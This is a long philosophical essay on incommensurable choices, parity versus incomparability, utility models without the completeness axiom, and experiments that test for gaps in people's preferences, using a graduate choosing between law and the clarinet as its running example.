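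An opponent could say that we compare papers only when we already assume they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−". Someone who suspects the papers are incommensurable can accept that sentence without feeling that the speaker has taken something for granted. By contrast, a speaker who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" does take for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari.

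Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if X is F and Y is not F, then X is more F than Y. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, for example, Kara is healthier than Sam. Among clarinet careers that differ only in salary, some are good and some are not, so at some point a small raise takes us from one that is not good to one that is. Suppose the career on £30,000 is not good and the one on £31,000 is. A legal career then can't be incommensurable with both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career on £30,000, and if it isn't good, the clarinet career on £31,000 is better than it.

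A believer in incommensurability could accept that the test always fails at this one boundary. But similar boundaries separate the very good careers from the rest, and the extremely good from the very good. Each boundary removes more of the supposed cases, and it would be odd if a £1,000 rise made a difference only at these points.

Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity, and Gustafsson rejects the principle for "good". One can reject it and still hold that anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. Suppose that a good career must both pay enough to live on and be worth doing. Then a dull job that barely meets both standards is good and a brilliant one that pays a pound too little is not, but it is far from obvious that the dull job is better. Dorr and colleagues could reply that "good" has changed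 its meaning in this example, as they say "expensive" does when we call a $6 coffee expensive but not a $7 sandwich. They also insist that the general claim seems plainly true, as when we say that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy. At this point each side is relying on its own sense of what is obvious.

A better answer is to accept what Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl say about the English word "better". In *Consequences of comparability*, they allow that people can introduce new comparative expressions that break the rules they defend. The important question for a chooser is which preferences reason requires, and they concede that reason may sometimes not require us to prefer either option or to be indifferent. They take this as grounds for rejecting Rabinowicz's account of betterness as required preference. A graduate in that position faces the same practical problem as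 before, even if one of the careers is better in the ordinary sense of the word.

### What difference the diagnosis makes

If the graduate's problem is ignorance, a summer in a law firm or more advice may be worthwhile. Once the graduate can learn nothing more, they should choose the option that is probably better, knowing that the choice may be a mistake.

If the problem is vagueness, research into which career is better will not help. One rule that Andersson and Herlitz describe permits any option that is at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening of "better", so it permits both careers. When the comparison is vague, an employer with hundreds of applicants could adopt a convention, such as counting two years of experience as equal to a further degree, and apply it to everyone without overlooking any fact about who is better. If the applicants are incommensurable, an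 employer who adopts that convention is deciding something that their merits leave open, and can't defend it as merely clarifying the word "better".

The diagnoses also differ over the solicitor who leaves a job on £81,000 for the orchestra and later returns to the law on £80,000. On the vagueness view, at least one of these moves was a mistake, though it may be indeterminate which. Every sharpening sets a salary at which law and the clarinet tie. If that salary is below £81,000, the solicitor should not have left, and if it is above £80,000, they should not have come back. Every possible salary meets at least one of these conditions. An epistemicist will agree that there was a mistake and add that there is a fact about which move was wrong.

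If the careers are incommensurable, there may have been no mistake. Chang thinks the freedom to change direction at some cost is part of a rational life, and objects that the vagueness view forbids it. Broome thinks the student who makes such a pair of choices has done something wrong, and that the vagueness view's ability to explain why counts in its favour. A solicitor who can't tell which diagnosis is right can play safe by refusing to return for less than £81,000, unless the orchestra has taught them something they didn't know when they left.

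## Deciding whether the options are on a par or incomparable

Suppose the graduate has ruled out ignorance and vagueness, and still finds that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. Raz would conclude that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this goes too far, because the small-improvement test shows only that three relations fail to hold between the careers, and comparable things may be related in a fourth way.

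In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang answers the objection that "comparable" just means "better, worse or equally good" with a story about two people comparing the fish they have caught. One comes from a community that recognises only "better" and "worse", and calls two fish incomparable whenever neither is better. The other points out that a fish and its exact duplicate can surely be compared. The first person has overlooked a relation, not merely used a word differently. People who recognise three relations could be making a similar mistake, and Chang uses the chaining argument to try to show that they are.

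### The chaining argument

The argument compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, and adds an imaginary and terrible sculptor called Talentlessi.

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Imagine a sculptor slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect of creativity and otherwise the same. Repeat this with each new sculptor until the row ends with Talentlessi.
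3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is plainly more creative.
4. Between two very different items, a small difference in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
5. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor next to Talentlessi, and with the one after that, and so on back to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, though none of the three standard relations holds between them. They must stand in a fourth relation, parity.

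The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the row would be unnecessary, because both artists are comparable with Talentlessi. That assumption would be too strong, since two incomparable masterpieces might both be better than the same bad work.

The argument depends on step 4, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. Chang defends it by arguing that comparable things always have an evaluative difference between them, even if its size is zero, whereas incomparable things have none. It is hard to see how a tiny change to one career could remove the evaluative difference between it and another.

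Chang admits that the principle has exceptions. Some economists have held that one person's welfare cannot be balanced against another's. Suppose two people's welfare levels are (10, 9) in one state of society and (9, 10) in another. If a state is better only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, these two are incomparable. But raising the first person's level in the second state from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one respect has made the states comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases in which one respect can be balanced against another. On this view, options can be on a par in those cases, but may be incomparable when the respects cannot be balanced.

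The row also must not introduce a new value. As a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer joins the very rich, which may matter in its own right. Chang suggests giving the careers earlier in the row a small amount of the new value, or improving one option while worsening the other. One row that meets these conditions is enough.

### Is the key premise true?

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) compares the argument with a fallacy. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. The fallacy depends on the vagueness of "rich". Chang had argued that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good", but Elson points out that the boundary between sculptors who are worse than Mozart and those who are incomparable with him could still be vague, even if Michelangelo is definitely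 incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi is definitely worse. One small improvement would then seem never to make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, just as one more pound seems never to make a person rich.

If there is a sharp boundary instead, one sculptor in the row is comparable with Mozart and the next is not. The principle is just the claim that this never happens, so it will not persuade anyone who believes in the boundary. Elson concludes that the row of sculptors adds nothing to the case for parity, but does not claim to have shown that the argument is a fallacy. We know that the reasoning about pounds went wrong because a millionaire is obviously rich. It is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, so we cannot reject the argument about sculptors in the same way.

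Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that "comparable" cannot be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable is vague. Elson can agree, because on the view just described "worse than Mozart" is vague for the sculptors near the boundary. Chang's arguments against vagueness concern hard cases such as Michelangelo, not those sculptors. Chang cannot use Broome's collapsing principle here, because it would rule out vague edges for a zone of parity as well as for a zone of incomparability.

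A small change may also matter for a reason unrelated to vagueness. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, scores careers for salary and working environment, giving career A (10, 5) and career B (5, 10). The sequence leading to A starts with a badly paid career at (1, 5), and the salary then rises one point at a time. The badly paid career is worse than B in both respects, so we can tell that B is better without weighing pay against environment. Once the salary reaches 6, the career is better paid than B but has a worse environment, so comparing them requires a trade-off. Chang and Raz disagree about whether such a trade-off is possible.

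Chang might start the sequence with a career that pays slightly more than B but is still clearly worse overall. Boot replies that if the extra pay is only a few cents, we can ignore it without weighing it against anything. If the extra pay is substantial, someone who doubts that pay and environment can be balanced need not agree that B is better.

The graduate's judgements count against this last reply. The clarinet pays £40,000, and the graduate judges law to be worse at any salary below £60,000. That makes law on £50,000 worse than the clarinet even though it pays £10,000 more, a substantial sum. The graduate must have weighed the money against the attractions of music. Boot could answer that £10,000 is small compared with those attractions, and that being able to make such a lopsided comparison does not prove that we can weigh two large advantages against each other. This position is coherent,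 but Boot would need to explain why weighing works at £50,000 and fails at £80,000.

Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. If every difference consists of small differences in single respects, a row of such differences can connect almost any two things. Chang replies that the principle applies only in a limited range of cases. She adds that incomparable things have normative differences too, and presumably these also consist of small ones, so breaking a difference into small steps does not presuppose comparability. The claim that incomparable things have normative differences is hard to reconcile with Chang's original defence of the principle, which held that they have no evaluative difference. In the end, Chang can only urge readers to think about cases like Mozart and Michelangelo for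 themselves.

The chaining argument does not prove that parity exists. The best evidence for parity in the graduate's case is that the graduate can compare law with the clarinet at low and high salaries, which makes it odd to say that the careers cannot be compared at salaries in between.

### What parity would be

Chang describes parity in terms of two features of an evaluative difference, its size and whether it favours one of the options.

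| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | How large is the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better | Yes | Greater than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | Greater than zero |
| Incomparable | There is no difference | Not even zero |

Mozart and Michelangelo are creative in very different ways, but both are geniuses, so the difference between them is large but favours neither. Nothing is on a par with itself, since everything is exactly as good as itself. Like incommensurability in general, parity is not transitive.

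Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds this description obscure. Chang compared parity to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles by air whichever city one starts from. But one career can have more goodness than another, while neither city can have more distance than the other. How far north each city is would be a better analogy, but that difference has a direction, since Glasgow is farther north.

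Carlson therefore defines parity using only the relation "better than". X is *almost better* than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is better than Y, or everything worse than Y is worse than X. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option meets one of these conditions:

- It is better than one of the two and almost better than the other.
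- It is worse than one of the two, and the other is almost better than it.

Law can pay up to £120,000 without being better than the clarinet. Suppose that every career better than law on £120,000 is also better than the clarinet. Law on £120,000 is then almost better than the clarinet. Since it is also clearly better than law on £80,000, law on £80,000 and the clarinet are on a par.

The two states of society, by contrast, are not on a par, at least if welfare has no upper or lower limit. A state that is better than (10, 9) but not better than (9, 10) must leave the second person at 9. It might be (11, 9) or (1000, 9), but raising the first person's welfare never brings it closer to being better than (9, 10). So no third state has the required relation to both. This agrees with Chang's view that the two states are incomparable.

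Carlson does not argue that parity exists. To show that every pair fitting the definition is comparable, Carlson needs a strengthened version of the chaining argument. Someone who rejects that argument can accept that the definition picks out a real class of cases and still call those cases incomparable.

### Rough equality and permissible preferences

Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote that Proust and Keats need not be exactly equally great even if neither is the greater writer, and that this is not because we are ignorant of some precise truth. He later called such things "imprecisely equally good". According to Chang, Parfit sometimes spoke of six relations, a precise and an imprecise version of each of the standard three.

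Chang accepts that comparisons can be imprecise but argues that imprecise equality is not a kind of equality. Everything is equal to itself, and two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but imprecise equality has neither property. Chang concludes that Parfit should have recognised it as a fourth relation. This seems right, and "parity" is also the less misleading name. Carlson points out that when two things are roughly equal in the ordinary sense, either they are exactly equal or one is slightly better, and neither is true of the graduate's careers.

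Joshua Gert tried to explain the same cases without adding a relation. On Gert's account, "better" means roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". Two options are on a par when choosing either would not be a mistake, and this may remain true after one of them is slightly improved. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies that defining a relation in other terms does not eliminate it, just as red would still be a colour if we defined colours by wavelengths. Chang also objects that the definition fits incomparable options, since choosing either of them need not be a mistake.

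Rabinowicz avoids this second objection by considering which attitudes are permissible, not just which choices are. Faced with A and B, a person might prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Any one or more of these four responses could be rationally permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between A and B.

| Permissible attitudes | Relation | Number of combinations |
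|---|---|---|
| Only preferring A | A is better | 1 |
| Only preferring B | B is better | 1 |
| Only indifference | Equally good | 1 |
| Preferring A and preferring B, with or without the others | On a par | 4 |
| Only having none of the three attitudes | Incomparable | 1 |
| Any other combination | No standard name | 7 |

One of the unnamed relations holds when it is permissible to prefer A or to be indifferent, but not to prefer B. This account clearly distinguishes parity from incomparability. Careers in law and the clarinet are on a par if two sensible people can disagree about which to prefer, and incomparable if any preference between them would be a mistake. Incomparability must then be rare, because it is hard to think of options between which nobody may have a preference. The account also assumes that value should be understood through the attitudes it is fitting to have, an assumption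 Chang thinks we might reject.

In Gert's numerical model, each option has an interval instead of a single score, and one option is better than another if its whole interval is higher. Suppose the clarinet's interval runs from 40 to 90 and law's from 50 to 100. The intervals overlap, so neither career is better. An improved legal career would be better than the original only if its interval started above 100, which would also make it better than the clarinet. The model therefore cannot represent a small improvement to law that leaves the comparison with the clarinet unsettled.

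Chang proves that, on some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing intervals avoids such problems. It counts two options as on a par when one interval lies strictly inside the other. But suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A mixture of any two might be better than both of them but not better than the third. The intervals can't represent this, because one of the three juices must have the middle interval. Any mixture better than the juices with the widest and narrowest intervals would then also be better than the middle one. Gert has since proposed an improved model.

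Gustafsson objected in 2013 that Gert and Rabinowicz allow a fourth value relation but not a fourth kind of preference. If the arguments for parity are good, Gustafsson thinks, parallel arguments show that there is also a further kind of preference, which both accounts leave out. If the arguments are bad, there is no parity for the accounts to explain. The objection does not apply to Chang, who accepts that preference and indifference do not exhaust the attitudes we can take to our options, though it isn't obvious what the further attitude would be. Rabinowicz could reply that someone who prefers neither Mozart nor Michelangelo and is not indifferent between them has none of the three attitudes, which his account already allows.

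Some philosophers reject both parity and incomparability. Andersson's thesis *How It All Relates* defends the view that one of the three standard relations holds in every hard case, although which one holds may be unknown or indeterminate.

### What depends on the answer

Chang holds that only a comparison of the options can justify a choice, so nothing could justify choosing between incomparable careers. If the careers are on a par, they can be compared, and a choice between them can still be justified. Raz, by contrast, thinks a person may reasonably choose either of two incomparable options.

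Boot argues that it makes no practical difference whether the options are on a par or incomparable. In both cases, the graduate may choose either career, has no decisive reason to choose one over the other, and cannot treat them as interchangeable. The final decision depends on the graduate's will. Boot says that renaming the problem does not solve it, just as explaining an untreatable disease differently would not cure it.

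In 2005, Chang proposed that earlier choices can restrict what a person may rationally choose when options are on a par, but not when they are equally good. For example, a solicitor who gave up £81,000 for the orchestra could not then rationally return to the law for £80,000. Boot replied that the same restriction could apply to incomparable options. Chang has since come to think that such a return can be rational, so the restriction no longer distinguishes parity.

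Other supporters of a fourth relation have not claimed that it has special consequences for choice. According to Chang, Parfit thought we should treat imprecisely equal options as we treat incomparable ones, and Griffin thought we should treat roughly equal options as we treat equal ones. Griffin's advice is risky, because someone who treats the clarinet as equal to law at both £80,000 and £81,000 may overlook the difference in salary. Boot seems right that the graduate can decide without knowing whether the careers are on a par or incomparable, unless Chang is right that only comparable options allow a justified choice.

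Anyone who does want to classify a case can use the following checklist, once they have ruled out ignorance and vagueness:

1. Check that the covering consideration applies to both options. If it does not, they are noncomparable.
2. Imagine much better and much worse versions of one option. If none of them is clearly better or worse than the other option, this is evidence of incomparability.
3. Look for a version that is clearly worse overall but has a substantial advantage in some respect, like law on £50,000. This shows that at least some trade-offs are possible. A version that is worse in every respect does not.
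4. Ask whether anything prevents us from balancing the relevant considerations, as some economists thought when comparing different people's welfare. If so, the options may be incomparable.
5. Ask whether sensible, well-informed people could prefer either option. If they could, the options are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense.
6. If the answers conflict, call the options incommensurable and record the range within which neither is better. For the graduate, this is a legal salary between £60,000 and £120,000.

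## Writing down preferences that contain gaps

A range such as £60,000 to £120,000 describes how someone compares two careers. To work out what they prefer among many options, we need a rule that covers every pair. Economists normally use a utility function u, which gives each option X a number u(X), so that a person prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y).

Such a function cannot represent a gap. The graduate prefers neither law (A) nor the clarinet (B) to the other, so both would need the same number. A better-paid legal job (A+) would then score higher than B, even though the graduate does not prefer it to the clarinet.

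We could try to keep a single number for each option by adding a margin, so that the graduate prefers X to Y only if u(X) is more than t above u(Y). Luce's coffee drinker has preferences like this, and they do allow someone to prefer A+ to A but not to B. But after two such improvements in a row, the graduate must prefer the legal job to the clarinet. The graduate does not prefer B to A, so u(A) is at least u(B) − t. If the graduate prefers A+ to A, the improvement added more than t, so u(A+) > u(B). A second such improvement takes the legal job more than t above the clarinet. In fact the graduate prefers every £1,000 rise to the salary before it, yet dozens of these rises can be added without making the graduate prefer the legal job to the clarinet.

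### A set of utility functions

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory, conceded that people may not always be able to say which of two alternatives they prefer. They thought a theory without Completeness would need a list of utilities for each option, but did not develop such a theory. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, took up the problem. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote Aumann's view that real people violate all the axioms of the theory, but that only Completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

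Aumann kept a single function and asked less of it. Let p and q be lotteries, which yield outcomes with given probabilities, and let E_p[u] be the expected utility of p. Aumann looked for a function u such that:

- if p ≻ q, then E_p[u] > E_q[u]
- if p ∼ q, then E_p[u] = E_q[u]

These conditions work in only one direction. If the agent prefers p, then p has the higher expected utility, but p may also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference. Aumann showed that such a function exists when there are finitely many basic outcomes and preferences satisfy a mild continuity condition, but may not exist when there are infinitely many. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that another of the paper's theorems was false as stated. That theorem holds under a stronger continuity assumption, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

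The drawback of this approach is that we can't work back from the function to the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solved this problem by using a set of utility functions, U, instead of one:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The agent strictly prefers p to q if every function gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, and at least one gives p a higher one. If every function gives p and q the same expected utility, the agent is indifferent. If one function gives p the higher expected utility and another gives q the higher one, the agent's preferences have a gap between p and q.

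Dubra and colleagues proved that a set like this exists exactly when the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy two further axioms, Independence and Continuity. (They assume that the outcomes form a "compact" space, as any finite list does.) Independence means that if you like p at least as much as q, you also like a coin toss between p and r at least as much as a coin toss between q and r, and likewise for any other odds. Continuity means that if two lotteries change gradually, and you like the first at least as much as the second at every stage, you still do when they reach their limits. These are essentially the axioms of ordinary expected utility theory without Completeness. The preferences also nearly determine the set, which we can change only in trivial ways, such as rescaling a function, adding a constant to it or including averages of functions already in the set.

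Dubra and colleagues had asked whether a weaker form of continuity would be enough. McCarthy and colleagues showed that it is enough when the options vary along a finite or countable number of independent dimensions, but not in general.

A set of utilities can represent several things. Dubra and colleagues mention a coalition whose members have different aims, and which ranks two options only when nobody objects. For a single person, the utilities might represent the preferences that Rabinowicz counts as permissible, or the ways of making a vague word like "better" precise. Because the mathematics is the same in each case, a set of utilities that fits someone's judgements perfectly doesn't show whether their options are incommensurable or the comparison is only vague.

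### A worked example

Suppose an agent cares about how people fare, scored as h, and about how far its own project advances, scored as g. Its set contains the functions

U = w·h + (1 − w)·g, for every weight w from 0.2 to 0.6.

Option A = (10, 0) gives people 10 and does nothing for the project. Option B = (0, g) does nothing for people and advances the project by g. If people get weight w and the project gets 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores (1 − w)g, so A does at least as well as B when g ≤ 10w/(1 − w). That limit is 2.5 when w is 0.2 and 15 when w is 0.6.

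| Value of g in B | Scores at w = 0.2 | Scores at w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 2, B 1.6 | A 6, B 0.8 | The agent prefers A |
| 8 | A 2, B 6.4 | A 6, B 3.2 | Gap |
| 20 | A 2, B 16 | A 6, B 8 | The agent prefers B |

The agent prefers A when g is below 2.5 and B when g is above 15, and has a gap in between. (At exactly 2.5 it still prefers A, because the options tie at one weight and A does better at all the others. For the same reason, it prefers B at exactly 15.)

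With g fixed at 8, we can run the small-improvement test. Raising A to (11, 0) improves it at every weight, so the agent prefers the new version to the old. But the new version scores 2.2 against B's 6.4 when w is 0.2, and 6.6 against 3.2 when w is 0.6, so the gap remains. It also remains if we lower A to (9, 0), or change g to 7 or 9. People's score under A would have to reach 32 before the agent preferred A, or fall to about 5.3 before it preferred B.

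Only the two extreme weights need checking, because every other function in the set is a weighted average of the functions at 0.2 and 0.6. Together they imply that a point of h is worth at least a quarter of a point of g and at most one and a half points. The gap therefore widens in proportion to the amount of h involved. If A gave people 100 points of h instead of 10, the gap would be ten times as wide, running from 25 to 150 points of g.

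When the options differ by only one point of h, the gap runs from 0.25 to 1.5 points of g, a width of 1.25. This is why the small-improvement test needs a sweetening that is small compared with the differences between the options.

The function with w = 0.4 is one of Aumann's one-way functions because it agrees with every preference the agent has. At g = 8 it gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 4.8, but we can't tell from these scores that the agent has no preference between them. An option that maximises this function is always maximal, meaning that the agent prefers no available option to it. But as Dubra and colleagues point out, we need the whole set of functions to find all the maximal options.

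The example also bears on Broome's complaint that every option inside an incommensurable zone has the same standing. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose that incommensurability comes in degrees. One possible measure here is the share of weights at which B scores higher, which rises from about 8% when g is 3 to 96% when g is 14. By this measure, B improves relative to A throughout the gap. However, we cannot infer from the preferences alone how close B is to being preferred, because a set containing only the two extreme weights would produce the same preferences.

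Giving each option only the interval between its lowest and highest scores would lose track of which weight produced which score. A = (10, 0) and the option (−2, 8) both have scores from 2 to 6, but A scores 6 when w is 0.6, while the other option scores 6 when w is 0.2. Chang argues that options with identical intervals must count as equally good, since everything is as good as itself. Yet the two options in the example form a gap.

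A set of utilities can also represent Chang's case of the three fruit juices, which the interval models could not. Suppose each of three functions gives 3 to a different juice and 0 to the other two. A mixture of two juices scores 4 on the functions for its own ingredients and 1 on the remaining function. Every mixture then scores higher than both of its ingredients on all three functions, but lower than the third juice on one.

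### Bounded and persistent gaps

The gap between A and B is bounded, because a large enough g closes it. How large g must be depends on the highest weight in the set.

| How the agent values h and g | It prefers A = (10, 0) when | It prefers B = (0, g) when |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.4 only | g is below 6.7 | g is above 6.7 |
| w from 0.2 to 0.6 | g is 2.5 or less | g is 15 or more |
| w from 0.2 to 0.9 | g is 2.5 or less | g is 90 or more |
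| w from 0.2 to 1 | g is 2.5 or less | Never |
| Lexical priority for h | Always | Never |

When w is 1, the project counts for nothing, so A scores 10 and B scores 0 however large g is. If the set includes that weight, no amount of g makes the agent prefer B, and the gap is persistent. It persists only against increases in g. At g = 8, the agent would prefer A if people's score rose to 32. The agent can also choose B despite a persistent gap, which matters for whether such a gap in an AI's preferences would protect anyone.

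A weight of 1 also leaves the agent with a gap between (10, 0) and (9.999, 1,000,000). This is awkward because the second option leaves people almost as well off and advances the project enormously, so many people would find it clearly better. Chang (2022) raises a similar objection to Rabinowicz's account in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. If the permissible weightings vary enough to make a gap persist in one case, they may also create gaps in comparisons that seemed clear.

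A gap can persist without such an extreme weight if the value of the project has a ceiling. Suppose progress is worth v, which always rises with g but never reaches 12, and the weights again run from 0.2 to 0.6. When w is 0.6, B scores less than 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, while A scores 6, so the agent never prefers B. Once v exceeds 2.5, it does not prefer A either. But the project can still make up for small losses to people, since an increase of 1.5 in v offsets the loss of one point of h.

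### Persistent parity

Philosophers became interested in persistent gaps because of a puzzle of Parfit's. Imagine a large population with excellent lives. If we make each life slightly worse but add many more people, the result seems better. If we repeat this often enough, Transitivity implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

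One way to block the argument is to say that, at some step, the new population is incommensurable with the one before it. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) argue that if no number of barely worthwhile lives could be better than the original population, this gap must persist however many people we add. If adding more people eventually made the new population better than its predecessor, the argument could continue from that larger population. They consider the need for such a persistent gap a significant drawback.

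Chang agrees that parity has to persist in these cases, but admits that it usually does not, as with careers and salary. Chang thinks parity persists when there is already so much of something that adding more makes no difference to the comparison. For example, sixty-five years of excruciating torture and seventy years of slightly milder torture would both leave the victim "a shell of a person". Chang judges them on a par in painfulness, and thinks further years would not change this.

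Chang applies the same idea to populations, and suggests that a billion people living at subsistence level are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand such people. This is hard to accept, because Chang also holds that the extra lives add value. A gap can also persist without this claim. In the example with a ceiling, more progress on the project is always better than less, yet no amount of it makes the agent prefer B. But Parfit would have objected to the ceiling, because he thought that the value added by each additional life worth living never diminishes.

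Persistent parity is also hard to reconcile with the chaining argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because that argument draws on cases in which enough small changes settle the comparison. Chang replies that the argument's main principle was never meant to apply everywhere. This removes the contradiction but leaves less reason to classify a persistent gap as parity. The best evidence that law and the clarinet are comparable was that the graduate could rank them at both low and high salaries. A persistent gap provides only half of that evidence, because the agent prefers A when g is low but never prefers B when g is high.

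### What lexical priority costs

An agent that gives h lexical priority prefers A to B at every value of g. Unlike an agent with a persistent gap, it can't choose B without going against its preferences. Lexical priority therefore protects h much more firmly than a gap does, but it violates Continuity.

Suppose the agent can have a certain gain of 1,000,000 for its project, or a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of adding one point to h and otherwise no effect. The gamble has the higher expected h, so the agent prefers it. The same is true for any chance above zero. At zero the gamble offers nothing, so the agent prefers the certain gain. Continuity rules out this jump, because if the agent prefers the gamble at every chance above zero, it must like the gamble at least as much as the certain gain when the chance is zero.

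McCarthy and colleagues show that a set of utility functions can represent preferences only if those preferences are continuous in this sense, so no such set can represent lexical priority. Even Aumann's weaker condition excludes it. We can still write lexical preferences down as an ordered list, with h first and g as the tie-breaker, and they satisfy Independence. But almost anything an agent does will slightly change the chance that someone is helped or harmed, so the project would hardly ever affect the agent's choices.

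With weights from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent prefers the certain gain to the gamble. If the weights run up to 1, it has a gap between the two instead. Its preferences are continuous, but the slightest expected loss to people stops it from preferring any gain for the project, so it will have gaps between a great many ordinary actions. A ceiling on the project's value avoids this problem. With the ceiling, the certain gain scores far higher than the gamble at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6, and the gap between A and B remains.

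## Detecting gaps in what people and AI systems choose

A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps, but that does not show that anyone has such preferences. Gaps are hard to detect because people who have them still have to choose. A graduate who becomes a solicitor may have preferred the law, may have thought the two careers equally good, or may have had a gap and picked one anyway. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices straightforwardly reveal preferences if we assume Completeness, but that is the assumption in question.

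We can learn very little about gaps from a single choice by each person. If 60% of graduates choose law over music, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, would infer only that between 0% and 60% of them prefer law, because everyone who chose it might have had a gap. A test for gaps also has to rule out ties, which economists often ignore because they assume exact equality almost never happens. When Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, most behaved roughly as utility maximisers with at least one tie, and typically more than three.

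Researchers have tried several methods, and each can mistake something else for a gap.

| Method | Sign of a gap | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the choice with small improvements | Answers still vary after the improvement | Imprecise judgement, or a change of mind |
| Offer to postpone the choice for a small fee | The person pays | They expect to learn more, or like to keep their options open |
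| Offer a coin flip at several levels of improvement | The person takes it at more than one level | They like to hedge, or cannot detect the improvement |
| Allow the answer "cannot compare" | The person gives that answer | They mean that they are unsure, or that the options are tied |
| Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options | The share choosing each option changes | Ties, or inattention |

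### Experiments on people

People often choose differently when they face the same risky decision twice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable and complete preferences. On their own, these changes are weak evidence of gaps in preferences, because people who are indifferent or careless will also vary their answers.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked people to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them pay a small amount to postpone the choice until a later session. Some paid, though an indifferent person would have no reason to, since either option would do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer measured each gap as the range of sure amounts that a person could not rank against a lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. For example, if someone can't rank sums from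 €7 to €10 against an even chance of €20 or nothing, the gap is 3/20, or 15%. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person with complete preferences might also pay for time to think, if they expect to discover which option they prefer.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered a coin flip instead. Each subject named a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. The first urn's mixture was known and went from all red to all black across the choices, in steps of five balls. The second urn always held the same unknown mixture. In each choice, the subject could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device selected the urn.

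This is a small-improvement test in which each step changes the known urn's chance of winning by five percentage points, worth 75 cents on average. Someone who thinks the unknown urn offers a 50% chance should be indifferent at most once, when the known urn also offers 50%. But someone who can say only that the chance is between 38% and 57% will be unable to rank the urns when the known one offers 40%, 45%, 50% or 55%, and may take the coin flip all four times.

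About half of the subjects took the coin flip more than once. To check whether they were failing to notice small differences, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, and hardly anyone took the flip repeatedly. That result is good evidence against simple carelessness. It is also hard to reconcile with Danan and Ziegelmeyer's result, since both experiments compared lotteries with sure amounts. Perhaps the people who paid to postpone wanted time to think and had no gap. Or perhaps the coin flip fails to detect many gaps, because people who have them can still pick an option, as Cettolin and Riedl acknowledge.

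A person with complete preferences might also take the coin flip repeatedly because they like to hedge between a known risk and an unknown one. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Someone who likes to hedge should be willing to pay a little to keep the coin flip, whereas someone with a gap in their preferences need not be. According to *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022), about half of the subjects chose the coin flip several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Refusing a fee rules out a taste for hedging worth more than the fee, but not a weaker one.

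Even if these people had gaps, it may have been because they did not know the odds. Karni and Vierø distinguish incomplete beliefs, which leave someone unable to rank a bet on an urn with unknown contents against bets with known odds, from incomplete tastes, which leave them undecided even when they know all the odds. Their example of a hard choice is between one medical treatment that gives 20 more years at 70% quality of life and another that gives 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, but a patient may well doubt that the higher product makes the first treatment better. Raz's choice between careers is more like this choice than like a bet on an urn, so the urn experiments are only indirect evidence about it.

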